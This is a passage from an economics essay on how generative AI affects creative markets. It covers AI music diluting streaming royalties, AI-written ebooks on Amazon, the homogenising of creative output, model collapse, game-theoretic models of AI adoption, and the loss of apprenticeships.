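| Who adds ten tracks | Musician | Royalties | Cost of new tracks | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Each of the 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
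| One musician | The one who adds | $1,998 | $200 | $1,798 |
| One musician | Each of the other 999 | $999 | $0 | $999 |
| Everybody | Each of the 1,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |

A musician who doubles her catalogue gains $798 and costs each of the others a dollar. If they all double their catalogues, each has the same share of the pot as before and is $200 worse off. But a musician who didn't double hers when the others did would earn only about $500, so she does better to join them.

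This pot still holds $1,000,000 however many tracks people upload, unlike a pasture, where overgrazing reduces the grass, so most of the harm is a pecuniary externality. The exception is the $200,000 the musicians spend on extra tracks, though listeners might enjoy the wider choice enough to offset it. The total loss would be larger if good musicians gave up, or if subscribers got tired of searching and cancelled.

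### AI tracks on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer regularly publishes results from its software for detecting fully AI-generated tracks. The latest are in the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The table combines them with earlier Deezer figures from WIPO, Venable, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and two Music In Africa articles, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

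| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | Not given |
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | Under 3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

AI tracks' share of plays on Deezer jumped from 0.5 percent to between 1 and 3 percent in the two months before January 2026. That seems too sudden for a change in taste, and may partly reflect a change in how Deezer counts. Between January and October, uploads of AI tracks rose by half, but their share of plays stayed within that range.

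Most of these plays don't come from people. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of plays across its whole catalogue, and it pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake. If AI tracks get 3 percent of plays and 85 percent of those are fake, their genuine plays make up about 0.5 percent of the plays Deezer pays for. Other musicians would then lose about $5,000 from a royalty pool of $1,000,000. If Deezer had caught none of the fraud, they would lose $30,000.

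AI has added to existing streaming fraud, but these figures also imply that most of the fraud doesn't involve fully AI-generated music. Fake plays of AI tracks came to at most 2.6 percent of all plays in 2025 (85 percent of 3 percent), less than a third of the 8 percent that were fake.

The number of AI tracks uploaded is a poor measure of the harm to other musicians' earnings, because a track that nobody plays takes no share of the royalties. According to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026, Deezer decided to delete AI tracks that had gone unplayed for six months, along with those linked to fraud. Deleting the unplayed tracks saves storage but won't raise anyone's royalties.

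AI tracks may be a bigger problem on other services, because Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations, so people mostly have to look for them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to publicise how many AI tracks are uploaded. But *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with AI tracks making up a third of new uploads and less than 0.5 percent of listening.

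Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Three-quarters of the streaming users in the accompanying survey believed they had none. The 57 percent includes people with only a single AI song among 500 others.

Losses may also be larger than average in some genres. Lucian Grainge, head of Universal Music Group, complained to investors in October 2026 that AI imitations were polluting the blues charts, according to Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026). He wants streaming services to pay less for them. Universal, the world's largest record company, would receive some of the money saved. Even so, AI music could take a large share of blues listening while taking only a small share of all listening.

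### The forecast of a quarter of musicians' income

CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for creators, published a much gloomier forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Wendel, it put nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it.

With about two years to go, streaming is far behind that forecast. Even if all AI plays on Deezer were genuine and their share doubled every year from 3 percent, it would reach only 12 percent by late 2028. Growth could speed up if services began recommending AI music, because people seem unable to hear the difference. In a test that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2025, 97 percent of participants couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. But according to Michigan Public, a survey by the data company Luminate found that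 interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some listeners who had liked the idea turned against it.

The forecast could still prove more accurate than the streaming figures suggest, because musicians also earn money from music for advertisements and films, which Deezer's figures don't cover. A client who needs 30 seconds of cheerful piano can easily generate it. The phrase "at risk" is also vague, since revenue can be at risk without being lost.

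### A flood of novels

AI has made more headway in self-published fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,419 romances, thrillers, fantasy and other genre fiction ebooks sold on Amazon. Nearly all were self-published, and they came out between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector, and matched the results to daily sales figures from a major publisher.

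| Share of text detected as AI | Share of titles | Share of revenue around launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25 percent | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25 percent | 20.0% | 11.3% |

The books with more than 25 percent AI text sold poorly on average, but their share of quarterly sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The sample includes only self-published genre fiction released since 2023. Readers also still buy older novels, so AI's share of all fiction sold on Amazon must be lower.

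A few of the AI books were hits. One earned $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in its first year, before Amazon's cut. But an author can also do well by releasing many books that each sell few copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a romance author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That average of around 250 copies per novel wouldn't support someone who needs a year to write one.

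Most authors who take up AI don't go to such lengths. Of 824 authors who had published at least one book with substantial AI text, 385 later published more, and 287 of those 385 increased their monthly output. Like the musicians in the example, each author can gain by adding titles even if the extra titles lower everyone else's income.

### A misleading measure of dilution

Chakrabarty and colleagues' main evidence of dilution is that the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by 54 percent. However, the way they built the sample would have produced a fall even without AI.

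The sample starts with books published in January 2023, so in the first quarter it contains only new books. Three years later it contains books from 13 quarters. Suppose authors publish 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one.

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels on sale | 100 | 1,300 | 13-fold |
| Total revenue | $100,000 | $340,000 | 3.4-fold |
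| Revenue per novel | $1,000 | $262 | −74% |

In this market, every novel does as well as those before it, but revenue per novel still falls by 74 percent because most novels on sale in the thirteenth quarter are old. The actual fall of 54 percent could therefore come entirely from ageing titles. It could also hide some real dilution, but we can't tell how much from the growth figures.

Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues added up each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. They repeated the comparison for AI-free books alone, so that poorly selling AI titles couldn't lower the average. Revenue per AI-free book fell in seven of the eight genres.

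This is much better evidence that human authors are earning less per book, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for books made with and without AI, even though AI books were already spreading. Something else must have raised demand that year, and part of the fall in 2025 could have happened because it went away.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is an unlikely explanation, because revenue per AI-free book rose by 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group where AI arrived last and spread least. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one of eight genre groups, and fantasy might simply have been in fashion.

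They also found that AI-free books held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63 percent in those with the most. Some of that drop is expected because more of the candidates are AI books. It would happen even if AI books brought in new readers and no human author lost a sale.

### What Kindle Unlimited adds

Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook service, pay a monthly fee to read as many of its titles as they like. Authors receive a share of a common fund based on how many of their pages people read. AI books should do well there because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author.

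The data fit this. AI-free books have a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but that lead is 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres where Kindle Unlimited titles are most common. These genres may differ in other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't claim that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference.

The study also doesn't measure payments from the common fund. It calculates revenue by multiplying copies by price, and its sales data don't separate purchases from subscription reading. AI books could reduce other authors' payments from the fund the way AI tracks reduce musicians' royalties, but no one seems to have published the figures needed to check.

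### Have readers gained?

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the same influx mainly from the reader's side. They estimated that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. In a random sample of over 48,000 books, the share with detected AI text rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than half in 2025.

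Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings to measure how much people read them. Books with AI text averaged about 6 ratings, compared with about 82 for the others. AI books are newer, but they still had about 61 percent fewer ratings after adjustment for age and subject. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI.

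Even so, three times as many books gives readers more to choose from. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, but those ranked below them were better. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the value of this to readers with a standard model of how people choose among products. They compared the consumer surplus from all of a year's new books with the surplus readers would have had from that year's AI-free books alone. AI books added 0.4 percent to the surplus in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

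The first version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, published in January 2026 under a different title, projected a long-run gain of between a quarter and a half. The latest version reports only that the gain was modest. It also reports that authors who were already publishing before AI now release more books overall and about as many AI-free books as before.

The model assumes that AI didn't change the number or quality of books written without it. If competition from AI discouraged some authors from writing, the calculation leaves out the books readers lost, and the true gain is smaller.

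### Where the two studies disagree

One study finds human authors doing worse and the other finds them as productive as ever. They can both be right, because an author's output and her income are different things. If she used to publish one novel a year that earned $6,000, and now publishes two that earn $4,000 each, her output has doubled and her income has risen by a third, but she earns a third less for each novel.

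| | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Reimers and Waldfogel |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Self-published genre fiction with some sales, 2023 to early 2026 | All kinds of new ebooks, 2020 to 2025 |
| Text checked for AI | The whole book | The first 1,000 words |
| Measure of success | Revenue around launch | Ratings, projected to six years after release |
| AI-free books | Lower revenue per book in seven of eight genres | About as many ratings per book as before |

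The findings in the last row conflict. If AI-free books were losing readers, they should also be getting fewer ratings. The conflict may arise because Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithms of the ratings, which reflects the typical book, while a few bestsellers can dominate average revenue. Bestsellers could have lost sales while the typical book's sales held steady. Self-published romances may also be losing more sales than ebooks in general, which include cookbooks, histories and novels from large publishers.

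Reimers and Waldfogel's model implies some dilution, although they don't report it. Their surplus estimate for 2025 is consistent with AI books accounting for about 12 percent of the reading of that year's releases. In the model, some of that reading is extra and the rest replaces reading of other books. For every 100 books people would have read without AI, they now read about 107, of which 13 contain AI text and 94 do not. AI-free books therefore lose about 6 percent of their readers. The loss ranges from about 3 to 10 percent under the other assumptions they tried about how readily readers swap one book for another.

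Nobody has observed that loss directly, and a fall of 6 percent might not show up in a measure as rough as the number of ratings. But such a loss means that readers can gain from AI books while human authors lose income. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly say that readers may benefit from lower prices and more variety, and that the overall effect on welfare is unclear.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors with the weakest records were the most likely to adopt AI. Their departure from the AI-free group should have raised its average, so the fall in AI-free revenue is harder to attribute to successful authors leaving the group. Detection errors could still distort the results of both studies, because an AI book that the detector misses is counted as human.

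The evidence from books therefore supports the claim that dilution reduces human authors' income, probably moderately, more than it supports premise 4. Some of the money they lose goes to other authors, and readers keep some of it when they buy cheaper books. Readers would end up worse off only if authors stopped writing books that readers would have valued more than the AI books they got instead. Established authors had not cut back by the end of 2025. But a novel can take years to write, so some books published in 2025 were begun before their authors knew how much the market would change.

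## Does AI use wear down the variety that later work draws on?

Readers could be worse off if books became more alike, even if authors wrote as many as before. Books could become more alike directly, when many authors take ideas from the same software, or more slowly, if later software is trained on their work and offers everyone a narrower range of ideas.

### Better stories that are more alike

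Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned about a third to work alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, some only once and others up to five times, and nearly nine in ten did. Another 600 people then rated about six stories each without knowing which writers had access to AI.

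The raters scored stories 5.4 percent higher for novelty when the writer could get one AI idea, and 8.1 percent higher when the writer could get five. They also thought these stories suited the audience better and were more likely to be published. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale where 100 means identical. Stories by people working alone scored about 90. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

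The increases of 10.7 and 8.9 percent that Doshi and Hauser describe are shares of the 8.1-point gap between the lowest and highest scores among people working alone. The average similarity itself rose by less than 1 percent. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't clear that a reader would notice it.

Doshi and Hauser see the beginnings of a social dilemma here. Writers who learn that AI ideas earn better ratings have a reason to use them more, which makes stories more alike. But the experiment measured only the gain to individual writers. Raters usually saw two stories on each topic, and on average they still found the AI-assisted ones more novel. Someone who read 200 of them might feel differently, but nobody tested that, so the result supports premise 2 more than premise 4.

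*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) also raises a doubt about the measure. Doshi and Hauser fixed the number of sentences but not the number of words, so if AI ideas led people to write longer stories, some of the added similarity may just reflect length.

### Where the sameness comes from

Other experiments mostly point the same way. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier results, found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the estimate is based on only six results.

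Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that the request, not the software, caused the similarity. In the original experiment, every writer who wanted an idea for a given topic had sent GPT-4 the same sentence. When Wan and Kalman sent one of those sentences 30 times, the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91. They then asked a newer model to write as ten invented people, and plots written as different people had an average similarity of 83. The most distinctive of the ten, a comedy lover from the Caribbean named Carlos, produced a plot about a hotel that floats off into space.

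Wan and Kalman gave these plots to a new group of writers and collected 97 stories. Stories by people with access to the plots were no more alike than stories by people working alone. The sample was small, but the estimates are precise enough that an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's is unlikely.

So software can help people without making their work more alike if it gives different people different ideas. Users can't easily arrange this themselves. A café owner can tell whether her poster looks good, but she doesn't see what the program drew for other cafés. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* similarly argues that current tools give people plenty of practice in steering the output but no help in judging whether others would get much the same thing.

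It also matters who comes up with the idea. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write 1,000-word stories, first alone and then with ChatGPT. In one group, the AI came up with the idea and outlined, wrote and edited the story, while the student only approved or rejected the results. These stories were less varied, and worse on some measures of quality, than those of students who stayed involved in the idea and the outline. This is discouraging for illustration, where clients increasingly include an AI image in the brief.

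Rewards can restore some of the variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one trial in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 Mini as they liked. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality.

The AI's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". People then changed the drafts substantially, which restored much of the lost variety but not all. The final AI-assisted texts were still clearly more alike than the human ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven measures, but its effect on the stories was too small to distinguish from chance.

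People who copied little from the AI generally wrote stories as varied as those of people working alone. But those who copied more tended to have more experience with AI. If that experience led them to copy more, stories could become more alike as more people get used to these tools.

Some evidence points to a gain in variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI programs or both produced stories over many rounds. Variety fell in the AI-only networks but rose in the mixed ones, which ended with the most. Variety also rose slightly on the picture library that allowed AI images. AI seems to do worse on its own, since *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research that found substantially more variety across collections of human work than across collections of AI work. Variety therefore seems most likely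 to fall when AI supplies the ideas and people accept them with few changes, and least likely to fall when AI is one influence among several.

### Does competition bring variety back?

In most of these experiments, the writers had nothing to gain by being different, whereas a publisher does. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, compares markets that reward being different to the word game Scattergories. Players might have to name a fish beginning with S, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player whose rival is using ChatGPT would do well to use something else, because ChatGPT could give them both the same answer.

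Raghavan proves that stronger competition leads to more variety, but still to less than would be best for everyone. In an invented example, two publishers are choosing covers for thrillers. A familiar style attracts 300 readers, split evenly among the publishers who use it, and an unusual style attracts 100 different readers. If both publishers choose the familiar style, each gets 150 readers, so neither wants to switch and get 100. Yet one cover of each kind would reach 400 readers in total instead of 300. If four publishers all use the familiar style, each gets only 75 readers, so one of them would gain by switching.

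This pressure is weak where buyers don't compete. A surf school in California loses nothing when a junk hauler in South Carolina uses nearly the same flyer. So competition is more likely to protect variety in novels and book covers than in posters for small businesses.

### How a model could collapse

In the cases so far, the software stayed the same while people used it. Model collapse is a possible effect on the software itself, and it can start by chance. For example, a model might learn from 100 human drawings of trumpets, one of which is in an unusual style, and then produce 100 drawings of its own, using styles in the proportions it learned. The chance that none of its drawings is in the unusual style is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

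If the next model learns only from those 100 drawings, any style missing from them is lost permanently. A style that survives faces the same risk in the next round, and the chance of losing a given style within ten rounds is more than 80 percent. Larger collections lose styles more slowly, but some styles are always rare enough to be at risk. Baumann and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and others that found this pattern in AI models, with the rarest kinds of content disappearing first.

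Models may also favour what is typical, which would speed up the loss. Raghavan points to research suggesting that training a model to produce answers people rate highly narrows its range. If each model trains on the previous model's output and uses an unusual style half as often as it appears there, a style that starts with a 10 percent share falls to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the human works. The table shows what happens to the 10 percent style after ten rounds under three policies. Under the second policy, each round adds as many AI pictures as there were human pictures at the start.

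| What each new model learns from | Share of the unusual style after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's pictures | 0.01% |
| All the human pictures and all the AI pictures so far | 3.4% |
| Half human pictures, half pictures from the latest model | 6.7% |

Keeping the human pictures slows the decline greatly, and keeping them at a fixed share stops it. Developers can do this only if they know which pictures people made, which gets harder as unlabelled AI work spreads. An archive also protects only the styles already in it, so it can't supply a new way to draw a trumpet if an illustrator never invents one.

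AI text has spread to Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers, according to studies that Baumann and colleagues cite, and to more than half of the new ebooks that Reimers and Waldfogel sampled from 2025. Yet models have improved greatly over the same period, so there has been no general collapse in their quality. Developers can filter the data they collect, keep older datasets and, in subjects such as mathematics, train on answers that a program can check.

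However, better models do not necessarily produce more varied writing. The drafts that began with "I woke up in" came from GPT-5 Mini, a newer model than the one Doshi and Hauser used. No program can check whether a story is fresh the way one can check a proof. The record since 2022 is therefore strong evidence against a loss of accuracy but much weaker evidence against a loss of variety.

### When half the population uses AI

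Baumann and colleagues model pairs of people choosing between human work, AI and no work. In their model, everyone switches to AI if collapse is mild, but only some people do if it is severe.

They illustrate the severe case with a benefit *b* of 4.5, a cost of 2 for human work (*c*ₕ), a cost of 1.5 for AI work (*c*ₐ) and a collapse strength *m* of 2. One person's human work adds half of *b*, or 2.25, to what each partner receives. AI work would add the same if hardly anybody used AI. When a share *x* of the population uses it, the benefit falls from *b* to *b* − *mx*, so AI work adds only

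(4.5 − 2*x*)/2 = 2.25 − *x*.

Each person's payoff is what both partners' work adds, minus her own cost. If both work by hand, for example, each gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. The table shows one person's payoff in every case.

| Her choice | Partner works by hand | Partner does nothing | Partner uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 − *x* |
| No work | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 − *x* |
| AI | 3 − *x* | 0.75 − *x* | 3 − 2*x* |

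Whatever the partner does, human work yields 0.25 more than no work, so nobody stays idle, and AI yields 0.5 − *x* more than human work. People therefore switch to AI when less than half the population uses it and switch back when more than half does. AI use settles at half the population (*x* = 0.5).

Someone who works by hand then gets 2.5 with a partner who does the same and 2 with a partner who uses AI. The two kinds of partner are equally likely, so she averages 2.25. An AI user also gets 2.5 or 2 and averages 2.25. Before AI, everybody got 2.5.

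| Share using AI | Human worker's payoff | AI user's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | – | 2.50 |
| One eighth | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| One quarter | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| One half | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The average rises at first and is highest when an eighth of the population uses AI. Even in this model, then, a complete ban would not be the best policy. But at that point AI users still do better than everyone else, so more people start using AI.

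Someone who uses AI saves 0.5 in costs, but her poorer work reduces what she receives by 0.5, so she breaks even. It also reduces what her partner receives by 0.5, which she doesn't take into account. At the end, half the population uses AI, so the average loss is 0.25.

Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers average welfare if two conditions hold:

- **People would do the task without AI.** This requires *b* > 2*c*ₕ, because a worker counts only her own half of the benefit. Here 4.5 is more than 4.
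- **Collapse is strong enough for human and AI work to coexist.** This requires *m* > 2(*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ). Here 2 is more than 1.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Where the two kinds of work coexist, an AI user must break even, so the harm to her partner equals the cost she saves. The average loss is that saving multiplied by the share of people who use AI. This holds even if quality doesn't fall linearly, as long as it is falling at the point where the population settles.

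Habit can make the loss bigger. A café owner who gets used to generating menus with AI might stop thinking of an illustrator when she wants a mural. Baumann and colleagues consider people who use the same method for routine tasks, where AI helps, and creative ones, where it does harm. In one of their examples, the loss is 0.12 if all the work is creative and grows to 0.75 as routine tasks increase to 56 percent of people's time. Above about 62.5 percent, AI brings a gain instead, because without it these people would do neither kind of work.

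### Does the assumed fall in quality fit the record?

In the model, with the same costs and benefit, AI makes people better off if *m* is below 0.5 and worse off if it is above 0.5. Nobody has measured *m* for illustration or any other creative trade.

AI use and AI quality have both risen since 2022, the opposite of what the model assumes if we read it as a forecast. Its defenders could answer that *m* is a comparison with a world where people used AI less, and that AI systems might have improved even more on cleaner material. Baumann and colleagues say that early damage may be too subtle to detect. That is possible, but then the observed improvement can't confirm the model. Developers who keep and label human work may also be holding *m* close to zero.

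The evidence better fits a different reading, in which the value of AI work could fall as its use rises because the results look alike, even if the software never gets worse. The fortieth AI poster on a street may be as well drawn as the first and still attract less attention. The proof covers this case too, since it doesn't depend on why the value falls. But the experiments on similarity don't show how much less people value the fortieth poster.

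Baumann and colleagues also go too far when they treat a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of damage. Everyone in their model does the same task at the same cost. In real markets, a café can use AI for a menu and hire a painter for a mural because each suits its task, and that mixture could leave everybody better off.

### Why another model finds no loss

In *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, Li (2024) also predicts that human and AI work will coexist, but for a more reassuring reason. The argument adapts a result from finance by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to do research, so prices could not reflect it all. Similarly, if AI supplied everything people wanted, nobody would create anything, and AI would have nothing new to learn from.

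In Li's model, each person either creates something at a cost *C* and gets a benefit *R*, or uses AI at a lower cost *c*. The benefit from AI, *r*(*λ*), rises with the share *λ* of people who create. If nobody creates, AI is worthless, and anyone would gain by starting to create. If everybody creates, AI is almost as good as human work and costs less, so some people switch to it. The population settles where the two choices pay the same:

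*R* − *C* = *r*(*λ*) − *c*.

With the figures from the previous example, *R* is 4.5, *C* is 2 and *c* is 1.5. Creators always get 2.5. If the benefit from AI is proportional to the share of people who create, one person in nine ends up using AI and also gets 2.5. Everyone would have had 2.5 without AI, so the technology leaves no one better or worse off.

In both models, AI users and people who work by hand end up with equal payoffs, at 2.5 in Li's model and 2.25 in that of Baumann and colleagues. In Li's model, people create for their own use, so a creator loses nothing when others turn to AI. AI users harm only one another, and people keep switching to AI until it no longer gives them an advantage. In the model of Baumann and colleagues, a person who works by hand shares the result with a partner who may use AI, so AI use lowers her payoff too. Coexistence therefore counts as a loss only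 if AI use also hurts people who don't use it.

Creative work partly fits both models. A café owner who pays for a hand-drawn poster still gets exactly the poster she ordered, as in Li's model. But she also sees AI posters all along her street, and her illustrator has fewer new drawings to learn from, which is closer to the other model.

Li's result also offers illustrators limited reassurance, because it rules out a world with no human creators but still allows one with very few. If AI needs new work from only 1 percent of people to reach a benefit of 4, the other 99 percent will use AI, and everyone still gets 2.5. No one in the model has to earn a living from creating, and anyone can start whenever it benefits them, whereas an illustrator needs years of practice. Li adds that the conclusion might change if AI could learn directly from the physical world, through sensors, for example, instead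 of from what people make.

### When everyone would be better off without the AI

The most pessimistic of these models concerns forums where people answer each other's questions, such as Stack Overflow for programmers. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models users who choose between such a forum and an AI service. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it. The AI is excellent just after training but then goes out of date, and its owner decides when to pay to retrain it.

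The name refers to Dietrich Braess's 1968 discovery that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. AI could have the same effect in a simple case where users choose between a forum and an AI, each picking whichever was better in the previous round. The forum is worth 1 per round to each user if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. The AI is worth 3 at first, and its value halves each round after that unless its owner retrains it.

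Everyone begins with the AI, so the forum is empty and worth nothing. The AI's value falls to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, but nobody leaves because it is always worth more than the empty forum. Since every customer stays anyway, the owner doesn't pay for further training. After five rounds the AI has given each user a total of about 5.8, and a full forum would have given 5. After six rounds the AI's total is 5.9 and the forum's would have been 6, and from then on everyone would have been better off if the AI had never existed. By round 20 the forum would have given each user 20, while the AI has still given less than 6.

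These users, unlike the café owner with her poster, would all go back if the others did too. They face a tipping point, like the publishers who wanted to commission covers only if enough other publishers did. A site where artists comment on one another's drawings could lose its users in the same way.

The harm isn't inevitable. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example, users drift back to the forum as the AI goes out of date, so the AI's owner earns most by training it in seven of the 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with the forum alone. They also show that a regulator could guarantee a benefit by limiting the time between training rounds. Competition might have the same effect, since a rival that trained more often would attract users from an outdated service, but the model has only one AI company.

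The model is also optimistic in that training always restores the AI to its full value, even if nobody has posted on the forum for years. If the AI needs fresh human answers to learn from, as Li assumes, frequent training would not be enough, and the regulator would also have to keep people posting.

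## If AI takes the small jobs, how do newcomers learn?

New human work also depends on people learning to make it, and illustrators learn partly by doing small paid jobs. A typical one is a spot illustration, a small drawing that breaks up a page of text. When a client hires a beginner for one, the fee also pays for practice that benefits later clients. If the client uses AI instead, they save the fee but leave it to others to give beginners that practice.

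### From spot illustrations to a picture book

Suppose a beginner needs to draw 50 spot illustrations before she is good enough to illustrate a children's book. She could earn $120 elsewhere in the time each one takes, but clients pay only $100. She accepts this because the book will pay $8,000, and she could earn only $5,000 elsewhere in the time it takes. Then AI drawings become so cheap that clients will pay no more than $40 for each of hers.

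| | Clients pay $100 | Clients pay $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for 50 drawings | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Value of her time | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Gain from the book | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Her total | $2,000 | −$1,000 |

At $40 a drawing she would lose money, so she never starts. The 50 clients use AI instead, which leaves each $60 better off, or $3,000 in total. The beginner loses the $2,000 she would have gained. If the book's pictures were worth $12,000 to the publisher, and nobody else can draw them as well, the publisher loses $4,000. Together, the clients, the beginner and the publisher are $3,000 worse off, although each client made a sensible choice.

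Higher book fees could fix this. If illustrators became scarce and the fee rose above $9,000, she would gain from training even at $40 a drawing, and the publisher would still be better off than without her. But she would first have to complete 50 drawings that leave her $4,000 short in total, and would find it hard to borrow that money.

The publisher could pay for her training, but a rival could then hire her. The economist Gary Becker used this reasoning to explain why companies spend too little on skills that workers can take elsewhere. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explains that many professions solved this by giving juniors routine work that earned more than they cost. Employers could then recover the cost of training before the juniors left. For example, a law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's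 review of contracts. If AI does that work, the firm has much less reason to train new lawyers.

### How much learning is left to sell

Garicano and Luis Rayo of Northwestern University model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the apprentice can't afford lessons and can't simply promise to pay later, so she pays by working for less than her work is worth. With AI doing the menial tasks, Rayo says, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives masters more knowledge to sell to apprentices.

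A simplified calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a trained illustrator produces $100,000 worth of work a year, and that both she and the studio value income 20 percent less for each year they have to wait. An apprentice works unpaid but can leave whenever she likes and live off the skills she has. To keep her, the studio has to raise her earning power by 20 percent a year. If it trains her for *T* years, her work is worth

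*T* × $100,000 × *e*^(−0.2*T*)

to the studio in today's money, where *e* is Euler's number, about 2.72. This is highest when *T* is five years. The studio then quickly teaches her enough to produce $100,000/*e*, or about $36,800 a year, and teaches her the rest slowly.

If AI can do only $25,000 worth of work by itself, this plan doesn't change. If it can do $60,000 worth, the studio has no use for an apprentice below that level. The studio has to start her there, which leaves only 2.6 years of training to sell her.

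| What AI can produce alone | What a trained illustrator produces | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $100,000 | 4.0 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $47,000 |
| $90,000 | $300,000 | 3.3 | 5 years | $552,000 |

If training her costs the studio $100,000, it is worthwhile in every row but the third. Garicano and Rayo's main result is that an apprenticeship is always at least as profitable as before AI if the ratio is above *e*. Below that, further improvements in AI can end the career.

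This model suits animation studios and advertising agencies better than it suits the beginner who draws spot illustrations for clients and has no master. Her clients don't teach her, so none of them has a reason to hire her for what she might produce in two years.

### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

Even if every beginner could afford to train, people might still learn too little, because some of the benefit of their learning goes to others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). A designer working out why nobody can read a café's poster from across the road learns something about that café's window, which her client pays for. She also learns something about posters in general, which other designers can pick up for free. In the model, effort produces both kinds of knowledge, but people are rewarded only for the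 first.

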